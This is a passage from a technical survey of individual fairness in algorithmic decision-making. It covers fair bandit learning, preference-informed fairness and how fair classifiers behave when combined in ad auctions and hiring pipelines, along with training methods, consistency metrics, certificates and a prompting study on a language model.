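| 1 | 0.042 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.010 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 2% |

At L = 2, the lender uses a lottery to decide on everyone with a score between 0.25 and 0.75. That is half of all applicants, yet the lender loses only 8% of what it could gain.

### Working outwards from the boundary

In this example, the best fair policy gives someone exactly on the decision boundary, at x = ½, a 50% chance. The lender neither gains nor loses by approving that person, but their probability q limits everyone else's. A higher q allows the lender to approve more of the good applicants just above the boundary, but also forces it to approve more of the bad ones just below. For L of at least 2, the total loss is

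((1 − q)³ + q³) / (6L²),

which is smallest at q = ½. The best q also depends on how many people are on each side. If four times as many applicants were just above the boundary as just below it, the first term would count four times as much, and the best q would be ⅔.

With two features, the boundary is a line, and the best probability may vary along it. Xue and colleagues proved that these boundary values are all the learner needs to choose. Once they are fixed, the best policy gives each person on the side where approval is better the highest probability that the constraint allows. This is the smallest value, over all boundary points h, of

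q(h) + L × (distance from x to h),

capped at 1. On the other side, the policy uses the lowest permitted probability, which is the largest value of q(h) − L × (distance from x to h), or 0 if that is negative. The result is fair even for people on opposite sides. A straight line between them crosses the boundary, and on each part of the line the probability changes by at most L times the length of that part.

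### The learning algorithm

When features vary continuously, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For an initial period, toss a fair coin for each person, which is exactly fair.
2. Use the observed rewards to estimate how much each action is worth for people with given features. The points where the two estimates are equal form the estimated boundary.
3. Solve the fairness linear program for everyone seen so far, using the estimated rewards.
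4. Extend the solution to all possible people, read off its values along the estimated boundary, and work outwards from there.
5. Use this policy until the number of rounds has doubled, then repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 4 first gives each new person the highest probability of approval consistent with the people in the sample. This alone would approve too many people on the side where refusal is better. Working outwards from the boundary corrects that. Xue and colleagues proved that the final policy is the best fair policy for the people seen so far, given the estimated rewards.

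In the experiments with 32,768 rounds, the coin tosses take up about 1,240 rounds, and the algorithm then updates its policy only five times. The programs can still be very large. The last one covers about 20,000 people and has about 400 million fairness constraints.

After the coin tosses, the algorithm does not need to experiment deliberately, because a fair policy already randomises near the boundary and so keeps producing data on both actions. This can fail if features take only a few values and nobody is near the boundary. For such populations, Xue and colleagues designed a second algorithm that acts on the most favourable reward estimates consistent with the data. With d features, it solves 4(d + 1)² linear programs at each update instead of one, which is 64 for three features.

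### How regret depends on the number of features

Apart from logarithmic factors, both algorithms have regret of order √T with up to three features. With four or more, it is of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)),

where d is the number of features. The first term is the usual cost of learning the rewards. The second is the cost of learning the best values along the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions, and it grows faster than the first.

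| Features | Regret grows as | Rounds needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | √T | 4 times as many |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| 5 | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | 512 times as many |

Without the fairness constraint, regret would be of order √T for any number of features, because the best policy depends only on which action is worth more for each person.

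Xue and colleagues also proved that no fair algorithm can do better than these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers L below 1 and measures distance by adding up the differences in each feature. It uses a problem in which the advantage of one action over the other is always x₁ − ½, where x₁ is the first feature. The boundary is therefore fixed at x₁ = ½, and the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing how the population is distributed. They divide the boundary into many small patches and, in each patch, place slightly more people on one side than on the other. The best probability for each patch depends on which side has more people, so the learner has to find the fuller side of every patch separately, and the number of patches grows quickly with the number of features.

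This is a worst case, and many populations are easier. In simulations with one to four features and L = 0.5, regret grew roughly as √T. Xue and colleagues think this is because the simulated populations were symmetrical, so that the best probability was ½ everywhere on the boundary. They then simulated a population with three continuous features and one with six categories, in which the best probability varied along the boundary. Regret grew roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

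In the simulations, the loss from requiring fairness also matched the prediction, falling roughly in proportion to 1/L² for L between 3 and 10 in every population tested. After 8,192 rounds in an example with two features, the learned policy earned 0.00055 less per person than the best fair policy. In a separate run of 16,384 rounds, it earned 0.00003 less.

Xue and colleagues also ran the algorithm on two real datasets, each time compressing people's features into three numbers. The first has 43,303 census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second has 73,462 job applicants, and the task is to predict whether they are employed. The learner earned a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. After 32,768 rounds, averaged over 50 runs, the share of correct predictions was:

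| Dataset | L = 0.25 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 74.31% | 76.76% |
| Employment | 54.01% | 57.47% |

Loosening the constraint 16-fold therefore raised accuracy by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points. This small difference does not show that strict fairness has little effect on accuracy, because the predictions were weak even with the looser constraint. About 76% of people in the original income dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would be about as accurate. The similarity metric was also simply the total difference between people's three compressed numbers, and nobody had checked it against human judgements of who is alike.

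## Does the guarantee hold when people want different things or decisions are combined?

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a rule may treat two similar people, but it doesn't account for what they want. This hardly matters for loans, since nearly every applicant wants approval. It matters more for jobs, courses or advertisements, which people value differently.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a university that assigns students to interviews for software jobs, using a similarity metric that compares their grades in computer science. Three students have equally good grades, so the distance between them is 0, but their first choices are three different employers, X, Y and Z. Individual fairness forbids the university from giving each student their first choice, because all three must have the same chance of each interview. An even lottery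 would be individually fair, but each student would have only a one in three chance of their first choice. Sending everyone to the employer that most students prefer would also be individually fair, but it would ignore the minority's wishes.

### Envy-freeness

Economists who study how to divide goods call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, apply this idea to classifiers. Let u(x, P) be the average benefit, or utility, that person x gets from the outcome probabilities P. A classifier h is envy-free if, for every two people x and x′,

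u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)).

A bank may then offer Bob a card with a higher annual fee than Alice's if Bob prefers that card's rewards programme. The definition requires information about people's preferences instead of a similarity metric. Balcan and colleagues expect preferences to be easier to estimate, for example from how often people click on an advertisement.

"Envy-Free Classification" examines whether a classifier that is envy-free on a sample, meaning that no one in the sample prefers another person's outcome to their own, stays nearly envy-free for new people. If the classifier can take any form, the sample has to be enormous. The proof uses a population with q features, divided into 4^q cells, where a coin toss for each cell decides which of two outcomes its members prefer. With ten features, there are about a million cells. Even a sample that covers half of them provides no information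 about preferences in the other half. Any method of extending the classifier therefore gives about half of the remaining people the outcome they don't want, and they envy those who got the other one.

A much smaller sample is enough if the classifier is a lottery over rules from a simple family. Balcan and colleagues measure simplicity by the Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of people for whom we can name two outcomes each so that, whichever of the two we pick for each person, some rule in the family assigns exactly those outcomes. The required sample grows almost in proportion to this dimension. Balcan and colleagues did not work out how to find the best envy-free classifier.

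Envy-freeness is too strict when people want the same thing. If a fourth student with much lower grades also wants employer X, that student will envy whoever gets the interview, so the university cannot reserve it for the better-qualified student. When all loan applicants want approval, any difference in their chances causes envy, so the lender must give everyone the same chance. In the earlier example with three applicants, the lender would have to approve all of them, for a total of 1 instead of the 1.4 that individual fairness allows.

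### Preference-informed individual fairness

Kim and colleagues combine the two ideas. Under preference-informed individual fairness, a rule may depart from the Lipschitz condition if the departure suits the person it affects. Write π(i) for person i's outcome probabilities. For every person i and every other person j, there must be some alternative distribution P such that

- D(P, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and
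- i likes π(i) at least as much as P.

The alternative P is a treatment i could have received that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, given what j gets. All three students can now have their first choice. For example, if we compare the student who got X with the student who got Y, the first could have received Y instead, but prefers X.

If the fourth student is at distance 1 from the others, the university may offer that student nothing. If the distance is 0.4, the alternative must be within 0.4 of a guaranteed interview with X, so at worst it is a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of nothing. The university must offer something the student likes at least as much as that alternative, such as a guaranteed interview with Y if the student values Y at least 60% as much as X.

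Every individually fair rule satisfies this definition, because P can be i's own treatment, and so does every envy-free rule, because P can be j's treatment. When there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, such as approval for a loan, the definition requires i's chance of getting it to be at least j's minus d(i, j), and j's to be at least i's minus d(i, j). This is the original Lipschitz condition, so with two outcomes the relaxation makes a difference only when preferences differ.

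A simpler definition lets i envy j by at most d(i, j), but it can permit treatment that helps nobody. Suppose two people are 0.5 apart and prefer different outcomes, each valuing their favourite at 1 and the other outcome at 0.5. If each person gets the other's favourite, each envies the other by only 0.5, so the simpler definition allows it, but preference-informed fairness does not.

### Computation and welfare

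The fairness linear program can include these constraints if D is total variation and preferences take one of two forms. In the first, people compare distributions by their average utility. In the second, they prefer one distribution to another only if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of satisfaction. Both forms produce linear constraints, so minimizing any convex loss remains tractable. But the program needs a separate alternative for every ordered pair of people. With 1,000 visitors and 66 archetypes, that adds about 66 million variables to the original 66,000. Kim and colleagues leave open how to handle other preferences, such as wanting exactly one of two outcomes or wanting variety.

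The benefit is measured by social welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities. Giving everyone their favourite outcome always satisfies the new definition, so the definition never lowers the highest attainable welfare. Individual fairness can lower it substantially. If everyone is at distance 0 from everyone else, and equal numbers of people favour each of k outcomes and value no other, the best individually fair rule achieves 1/k of the possible welfare, or a third in the career fair example with three employers.

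The loss can be nearly as large when the metric closely matches people's interests. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. A general advertisement is worth 1 to every visitor, and a specialist one is worth 10 to a tenth of visitors and nothing to the rest. For each advertisement, the distance between two people is the difference in what it is worth to them. Showing everyone their favourite gives an average value of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 per visitor. Because everyone values the general advertisement equally, individual fairness requires that they all have the same chance of seeing it. Giving the interested tenth a higher chance of seeing the specialist advertisement therefore lowers everyone else's chance of seeing the general one by the same amount, and the average is at most 1. With more advertisements, the ratio of the first average to the second can approach the number of advertisements.

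These figures describe the best rule for the people affected, but the decision-maker chooses the rule. Kim and colleagues give an example in which everyone is equally qualified and wants outcome p. The decision-maker would earn slightly more than ½ per person from p, but 1 per person by giving outcome q to one half of the people and r to the other. Individual fairness requires equal treatment, so the decision-maker chooses p. The new definition allows the decision-maker to assign q and r, even though nobody wants either, because nobody would prefer another person's outcome to their own. If the halves were two racial groups, this would be a form of steering. Kim and colleagues suggest requiring that total welfare, or each person's utility, be no lower than under some individually fair rule.

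The definition also assumes that the decision-maker knows people's preferences, but the decision-maker may estimate a minority group's preferences less accurately. When people say they are satisfied with an offer, as the Capital One testers did, that is weak evidence that they would have chosen it over a better one.

### Two advertisers and one slot

Processing one fair classifier's output preserves fairness, but combining several fair classifiers may not. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) began the study of this problem in *Fairness Under Composition*, using advertising as their main example.

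Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for one slot on a web page. Two visitors, one a new parent, are equally qualified for the job, so the employer's metric places them at distance 0 and the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The seller's metric places them 0.5 apart, and the seller bids for the parent with probability 0.7 and for the other visitor with probability 0.2. Each advertiser is individually fair. But if the seller always outbids the employer, the parent sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24 and the other visitor with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64, a gap of 40 percentage points despite their equal qualifications.

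Settling ties with a coin toss narrows the gap to 20 points but does not close it. Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any way of settling ties and any two tasks whose metrics include intermediate distances, some pair of classifiers that are each fair alone is unfair when combined. They cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which ads for science and technology careers that were meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of high demand for some groups' attention. An employer could also exploit this effect to keep women from seeing a technical job, by aggressively advertising a team management job for which more women qualify.

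Their simplest remedy is to draw one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and let only that advertiser decide whether to fill the slot. With even odds, the example changes as follows:

| | New parent | Other visitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller outbids employer** | | |
| Job advertisement | 24% | 64% |
| Household advertisement | 70% | 20% |
| Empty slot | 6% | 16% |
| **Random draw first** | | |
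| Job advertisement | 40% | 40% |
| Household advertisement | 35% | 10% |
| Empty slot | 25% | 50% |

The platform can do this without cooperation between advertisers, but doing so leaves many more slots empty. Kim and colleagues showed that no individually fair method can guarantee a larger share of the attainable welfare in the worst case.

The other remedy is to adjust the losing advertiser's classifier to offset the competition. Here, the employer could bid for the parent every time and for the other visitor with probability 0.375, so that each sees the job advertisement 30% of the time. To do this, the employer would have to know how the seller bids.

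Preferences could instead justify the original gap. When Kim and colleagues extend their definition to several tasks, they require the alternative to satisfy every task's metric. Here, the worst permitted alternative for the parent is a 64% chance of the job advertisement and no household advertisement. The original result therefore passes if the parent values the household advertisement at least 57% as much as the job advertisement. This is a weak requirement, because a parent who clearly prefers the job advertisement could still see it far less often than someone equally qualified.

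Group measures can hide the same problem. Suppose 60% of qualified men see the job advertisement. New mothers make up 40% of qualified women, and the seller outbids the employer for all of them. If the employer reaches 60% of the other women, only 36% of qualified women see the advertisement overall. The employer can restore parity by reaching all the other women, but new mothers still never see the advertisement. The employer may not even be allowed to record who is a parent.

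### Several chances, several hurdles

Some decisions matter only in combination. A student usually needs just one college place, so the chance of getting at least one offer matters most. Suppose two colleges, deciding independently, each admit one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and the metric allows exactly this difference of 0.49. The students' chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02, a difference of 0.73, which is more than the metric allows.

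Dwork and Ilvento found that more applications cannot push the difference above the limit if every student has at least a 50% chance at each college. A student's chance of being rejected everywhere is the product of the chances of rejection at each college. Each of those chances is at most ½, so multiplying by one at least halves the other colleges' contributions to the difference. The result also requires the students to apply to the same colleges. If each college admits two identical students with probability 0.3, the one who can afford six applications has an 88% chance of a place, while the one who can afford two has a 51% chance.

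A student may also need more than one favorable decision. Dwork and Ilvento imagine ten equally qualified students admitted to a university, two of whom can already pay. The financial aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, say 40%. The admissions and financial aid offices each treat all ten students identically, yet the two with money are sure to be able to attend, while the other eight have only a 40% chance.

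Decisions also depend on each other when the number of places is fixed. If an employer considers applicants in order of arrival until the jobs run out, people who hear about the jobs early through friends have an advantage, even if the employer judges each applicant fairly. The employer can instead put all applicants in random order and apply a fair classifier to each in turn until the places are full. If the number of applicants left falls to the number of places left, the employer accepts all of them. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this method is individually fair. No method works if someone hostile controls the order and the employer does not know how many people will apply.

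The problem also affects the well-known Gale-Shapley algorithm, which uses doctors' and hospitals' rankings of each other to find a stable matching, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, showed that the algorithm can treat similar doctors unfairly even if every hospital is indifferent between them. They designed algorithms that achieve both preference-informed fairness and a form of stability, provided that the hospitals' preferences are fair and every distance is 0 or 1. Without either assumption, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Gale-Shapley can guarantee both.

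### Pipelines

Many decisions are made in stages, and only the people who pass one stage are considered at the next. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study a company that hires a team and later promotes one of its members. Even if the hiring is individually fair and the promotion is individually fair within each team, the combined result can be arbitrarily unfair, because a person's chance of promotion depends on their teammates.

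In their example, the distance between two people is the difference between their qualification scores. Alice and Frank both score 0.8. Alice's teammates score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, while Frank's score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each team promotes one person and favours its strongest members as far as fairness within the team allows. Alice then has a 35% chance of promotion and Frank has a 57% chance. Frank's teammate with a score of 0.6 also has a better chance than Alice's teammate with 0.7.

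A company can cause this with good intentions, for example by placing talented minority recruits together for mutual support while spreading talented majority recruits across other teams. The minority recruits then compete with one another for promotion. If the company instead makes each talented minority recruit the only strong member of a team, that person stands out for promotion but loses when bonuses depend on the team's average. In the example, such a bonus pays Alice 60 and Frank 40. Neither way of forming teams is safe unless the company knows how it will later reward people.

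Checking that teams have similar average quality is not enough either, because a malicious company could still pair nearly every minority recruit with a slightly stronger majority teammate.

The result also depends on whom the auditor counts. Suppose two candidates are 0.1 apart under the metric. Each has a 10% chance of being hired, but they are never hired onto the same team. Once hired, one would have a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Among all applicants, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, and the metric permits this 8-point difference. Among those hired, the difference is 80 points. Dwork and colleagues consider this second comparison particularly important when promotion comes long after hiring.

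Their remedy is to make the hiring stage robust, meaning it stays fair under every later scoring rule a stated policy permits. Similar people must have similar chances of joining teams on which the policy guarantees them similar treatment. For example, if Alice and Frank had equal chances of taking either place, each would have a 46% chance of promotion on average.

Robust methods exist for two types of policy. In the first type, replacing a team member with a similar person barely changes how the company treats that position. Filling a fixed number of places with the random-order method then keeps people's overall chances fair, but fairness among those hired needs a different method. In the second type, scores depend only on how many people of each quality level a team contains. The company can then plan the mix of levels, within limits, and use any fair method to choose people within each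 level. For some other policies, no robust method exists.

### Checking one system at a time

A regulator who tests each system separately can wrongly pass or wrongly fail them. The employer and the seller of household goods would both pass, although together they treat the parent unfairly. If the employer then adjusted its bids to correct this, it would fail the test, because it would bid for two equally qualified people with probabilities of 1 and 0.375.

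The regulator therefore has to decide which final outcome matters, such as seeing the job advertisement or being able to attend college, and measure people's chances of reaching it. For advertising, the regulator needs data from the platform, since no single advertiser can see how often its rivals outbid it. The platform is also the party that can carry out the random draw.

Testing a whole pipeline at the end is harder because the company may change its pay policy after hiring, and the manager who sets bonuses may not know how an earlier stage screened applicants. Dwork and colleagues think requirements on future designs are nearly unenforceable. A regulator could instead require the company to state in advance which scoring policies it may use, and then check that its hiring method is robust to all of them.

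## How well does the approach work on real data?

The fairness linear program calculates exact probabilities for a fixed list of people. Many decision systems use neural networks, which turn a person's features into a prediction through layers of adjustable weights. A network has to handle people who are not on any list, and the Lipschitz condition is not convex in the network's weights. Researchers therefore try to enforce the condition by changing the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards. Most of these methods reduce violations but do not rule them out.

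### Changing the data before training

In 2013, Richard Zemel, Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi and two colleagues published an early method that learns a fair representation, a new description of each person that replaces the original features. Olson and colleagues summarise the aim as removing information about protected attributes while keeping what the task needs. The method chooses a small number of prototypes, which are reference points among people's features, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each one, with nearer prototypes more likely. Training adjusts the prototypes to predict outcomes well and preserve most of the original information, while giving the protected group and everyone else the same average probability of belonging to each prototype.

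These prototypes resemble the archetypes of the 2011 framework. People with similar features have similar probabilities of being assigned to each prototype, and a decision based only on the prototype cannot increase the difference between those probabilities. But the training enforces statistical parity between groups and doesn't limit how differently the model may treat a given pair of people.

In 2019, Preethi Lahoti and colleagues moved closer to the pairwise condition. Their method starts from a graph that links people whom someone has judged equally deserving, including people from groups whose raw scores are hard to compare. It then learns a representation meant to put linked people close together and otherwise keep the neighbourhoods of the original data. A classifier trained on this representation tends to treat linked people alike, although it can still separate them if its output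 changes sharply enough over short distances. Learning such a representation is nearly the same task as learning a metric because, as Olson and colleagues point out, a Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance between people after a linear change of their features.

Hantian Zhang and colleagues' iFlipper (2023) changes some of the recorded outcomes in the training data, but not the features, so that fewer similar people have opposite outcomes.

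### Training against the worst similar counterpart

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more interview calls than those with African-American names. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this kind of experiment into a training method, SenSR.

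SenSR needs a list of sensitive directions, which are combinations of features that vary with race or sex. An expert can supply them, or an algorithm can estimate them from data. The metric ignores any difference along these directions and measures the straight-line distance in all the others. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of people whose outcomes are known.
2. For each person, search for the features that maximise the model's loss minus λ times the squared distance from that person. These features describe the worst comparable counterpart.
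3. Raise λ if the average squared distance to the counterparts is above a budget ε, and lower it if the average is below.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its loss on the counterparts.

Here λ sets the penalty on squared distance. If one counterpart has a loss of 0.3 at a squared distance of 0.1, and another has a loss of 0.5 at a squared distance of 0.5, λ = 1 favours the first and λ = 0.2 favours the second. The counterparts do not have to be real people, so the search can find unfair treatment that comparing pairs in the data would miss.

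SenSR measures the model's errors on the counterparts, so its notion of fairness depends on the recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) instead compares each person's prediction directly with their counterpart's. It searches for the counterpart whose prediction differs most from the original person's, again with a penalty on distance. It then minimises the ordinary loss on the original people plus ρ times the average difference between the paired predictions. A larger ρ puts more weight on fairness.

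A model meets the underlying definition if no way of moving people to new features by an average distance of at most ε changes its output by more than δ on average. Any rule that satisfies the 2011 Lipschitz condition meets this definition with δ = ε. Because the definition limits only the average change, a model can meet it and still treat some people unfairly. With δ = 0.05, as many as 20% of people may have a counterpart within ε whose output differs from theirs by 0.25 or more. The definition also limits differences only at the chosen scale ε, whereas the Lipschitz condition applies at every distance.

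### Smoothing predictions after training

Felix Petersen and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for models that are already trained. It requires the model's predictions and a similarity graph, but not the training data. The designer links people who are close under the metric and gives each link a weight w, larger for closer pairs. An algorithm then replaces the original predictions p with new ones f that minimise

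Σᵢ (fᵢ − pᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The first sum keeps the new predictions near the old ones, and the second pulls the predictions for linked people together. For two identical applicants with predictions of 0.8 and 0.4, a link of weight 1 and λ = 1, the result is 0.67 and 0.53. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 + 2λ) but never closes, although the Lipschitz condition requires identical people to receive the same prediction. The penalty also applies to differences that the condition would permit, because it makes no allowance for the distance between linked people.

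### Measuring individual fairness

Zemel and colleagues also introduced the consistency score, which compares each person's predicted outcome, ŷ, with those of their k nearest neighbours. The survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives it as

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − average ŷ of i's neighbours|.

If a lender refuses someone and approves three of their five nearest neighbours, that person contributes a gap of 0.6. A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same outcome as all their neighbours. The open-source toolkit AIF360 includes the score and uses five neighbours by default.

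The score is easy to compute because it doesn't need a task-specific metric. The original version finds neighbours by adding up the differences in every feature, whether or not it is relevant. It treats the five nearest people as comparable even if they are very different. A lender who refuses everyone also gets a perfect score of 1.

Counting the pairs that exceed their permitted difference, or averaging the excess, stays closer to the 2011 condition, but the result depends on how the limit is set. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can appear fairer when the limit comes from distances in its own internal representation. Suppose two models each have a gap of 0.3 between two predictions. If the first model's representation implies a limit of 0.1 and the second's implies 0.25, the excess is 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Ding and colleagues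 therefore fix one limit in advance for every model. They study models that perform several tasks at once and compare predictions across tasks, which is a different question from the 2011 one, but the same problem can arise in any test that uses a learned metric.

A flip test changes a name, race or sex and records how often the decision changes. Yurochkin and colleagues used two such scores on income data, one for race and gender together and one for the entry that records someone as a husband or wife. These tests are easy to explain and need no numerical distances. However, a model that never receives the changed field passes automatically, even if it infers the same information from other fields, so passing may show only fairness through blindness.

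### One score for each person

Consistency is an average, so two models with the same score can treat individuals very differently. Suppose that under one model, each person gets the same decision as four of their five neighbours. Under another, three-quarters of people get the same decision as all five, and the rest match only one. Both models have a consistency of 0.8, but the second treats a quarter of people differently from most of their neighbours.

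Madeleine Waller, Odinaldo Rodrigues and Oana Cocarascu addressed this problem in *Beyond Consistency*, presented at the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They proposed two further summaries of the individual scores. The first is the share of people whose consistency reaches a threshold. The second adds up those people's consistency scores and divides the total by the size of the whole population. With a threshold of 0.5, one model in the example scores 100% on the first summary and 0.8 on the second, while the other scores 75% and 0.75.

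In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) consider how to choose between classifiers when none is perfectly fair. They adapt individual scores to show how harm is distributed between groups, while keeping the evidence of harm to each person. Two models with the same number of violations can differ a great deal if one concentrates its violations on a minority.

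*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) extends Waller and colleagues' approach from yes-or-no decisions to probabilities and other numerical predictions. A person's score is the gap between the prediction for them and a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a distance τ, with closer people counting for more. Zhao and Ng also use the squared gaps as a penalty in training.

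If all pairs within τ satisfy the Lipschitz condition, no one's score can exceed τ. The converse is false, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0 and 1 scores 0, although their prediction differs from each neighbour's by 0.5. People with no neighbours also score 0. They made up only 1.5% of the income data, but about a quarter of a small dataset of heart attack patients. Zhao and Ng present the score as a relaxation of the pairwise condition and also report direct differences between pairs.

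The individual scores differ on who is treated inconsistently. For a network trained without a fairness penalty, the correlation between Zhao and Ng's ranking of people and the ranking based on Waller and colleagues' score was about 0.26 on income data and close to zero on the COMPAS court data. One person in the income data got the opposite classification to all five nearest neighbours but still had one of the lowest gaps under the new score. A regulator deciding whose complaint to investigate would often pick different people depending on which score they used.

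### Results on income and court records

SenSR and SenSeI now serve as baselines for newer methods. Zhao and Ng used them and several alternatives to train the same small neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using records of 46,447 people. To build the metric, they removed the directions in which the average features of sensitive groups differ, then applied another transformation fitted to the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of high earners and the share of other people that the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

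| Method | Balanced accuracy | People more than 0.005 from their neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| iFlipper, most accurate setting | 75.8% | 55.6% |
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Penalty on linked pairs | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Penalty on gap from neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% |

Petersen and colleagues use the same penalty on linked pairs to correct predictions after training. Here it is applied during training, so the table does not test post-processing. Models trained with either graph penalty are more accurate than SenSeI at a similar level of fairness. They are about 3 points less accurate than SenSR, but SenSR gives far more people predictions that are inconsistent with their neighbours'.

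The setup of the comparison favours the graph penalties. They directly target the kind of difference that the last column measures, and Zhao and Ng tuned them to match SenSeI's figure but ran SenSR and SenSeI on default settings. The two graph penalties differ by 0.2 points on a single split of the data, which is too little to show that either is better.

The same experiments measured results before and after fairness training with the new penalty. Ranking accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome being predicted above a random person who doesn't.

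| Dataset and penalty | Average difference between linked people | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 0.262 | 0.877 |
| Income, strongest | 0.197 | 0.874 |
| COMPAS, none | 0.280 | 0.674 |
| COMPAS, strongest | 0.089 | 0.618 |

On the income data, the strongest penalty reduced differences by a quarter with almost no loss of predictive performance. It also cut the share of people classified differently from most of their five nearest neighbours from 8.6% to 4.4%. On COMPAS, which has records of 7,214 defendants, the differences fell by two-thirds, but the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

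Some of the seemingly large difference of 0.197 that remains between "similar" people may be justified, because the graph defines similarity loosely. In the income data it links between 5% and 10% of all pairs, so a typical person in the test set has several hundred neighbours. Even the most distant neighbour is weighted about 97.5% as heavily as an identical person. Nobody asked experts or people affected by such decisions whether the linked pairs were alike.

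The effect of fairness on accuracy varied just as much in other datasets. In data on the salaries of 10,000 employees, a light penalty made predictions more consistent and more accurate, perhaps because it smoothed out noise. In data on medical insurance charges, every gain in pairwise consistency made predictions less accurate. Zhao and Ng repeated their experiments with five random splits only for two small datasets, which were used to predict who would die or be rearrested sooner. The model correctly ranked 67% of comparable pairs of heart attack patients without a penalty and 54% with a strong one. For released prisoners, the figure rose from 56% to 64%.

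### What a certificate can prove

Good results on a test set do not rule out unfair treatment of someone outside it. A certificate is a proof that covers people who were not tested, and it can be statistical or formal.

The statistical route calculates SenSeI's worst average difference on a sample of n people and adds a margin of error. Yurochkin and Sun proved that the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and holds for every model in the class, including one trained on the same sample. But if distances and outputs both range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the margin is at least 480/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 requires a sample of at least 23 million people. The certificate also limits only the average difference, so it cannot guarantee that a particular applicant is treated fairly.

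A formal certificate comes from the network's weights. Suppose one layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 2, the next by at most 3, and the final step that produces a probability by at most ¼. Then for every pair of people, the output changes by at most 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5 per unit of distance. The Lipschitz condition allows at most 1, so this calculation does not certify the network, but the network might still be fair because there may be no pair that is stretched by the maximum at every layer.

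A local certificate is easier to obtain. For one applicant, software calculates limits on the network's output over all feature values within ε of the applicant's. If the output always lies between 0.62 and 0.66, the outputs for the applicant and any counterpart within ε differ by at most 0.04. The certificate covers only feature values near that applicant's, so the tester must repeat the calculation for everyone else. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wicker and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and Sun (2025) on formal certificates and on training methods that build the guarantee into the network.

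No certificate can show that the metric is right. In SenSR's theorem, an error in the metric adds a term to the margin that does not shrink as the sample grows. A certificate also assumes that the recorded features are genuine. Applicants may imitate nearby accepted people, because a fair rule must treat them similarly once their features match. Lv and colleagues train a classifier on simulations of this behaviour and report more consistent decisions. But their definition of fairness requires identical yes-or-no decisions for any two people within a fixed radius of each other, and without randomness this can force a lender to give everyone the same decision.

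### Language models

Some earlier methods already applied to text. Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on predicting people's occupations, detecting toxic comments, and predicting income. These experiments tested the average version of individual fairness on classifiers trained for a single task.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, instead put the Lipschitz condition into the prompt for a general language model, Qwen3-14B. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical examination, paired each with the question whose embedding was most similar, and gave the model both together. They instructed it to identify the decisive clinical features, score each answer, give similar scores to similar cases, and avoid relying on age, sex or race unless they were clinically relevant. When a question appeared in two pairs and got different answers, they prompted the model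 again to reconsider and state its confidence. Accuracy rose from 68% with ordinary prompts to 84%.

This is a large gain in accuracy, but not a test of the 2011 condition. Instructing the model to treat similar cases similarly does not force it to do so, and the evaluation did not compare differences in its answers with distances under a metric. The cases are examination questions, whose similarity depends partly on wording. One closely matched pair shares a summary of a drug trial, but the first question is about why a standard error is larger and the second is about which statistical test to use. The improvement may also come from other changes, since the ordinary prompts lacked the second question, the scoring procedure and the review step.

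A direct test would run a model repeatedly on many pairs of applicants, estimate each applicant's chance of approval from the decisions, and compare the difference between the two chances in each pair with a distance set in advance. Tests that change only an applicant's name or sex cover only the pairs at distance 0, so they cannot show whether a model treats applicants too differently when their qualifications differ slightly.

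### Use outside research

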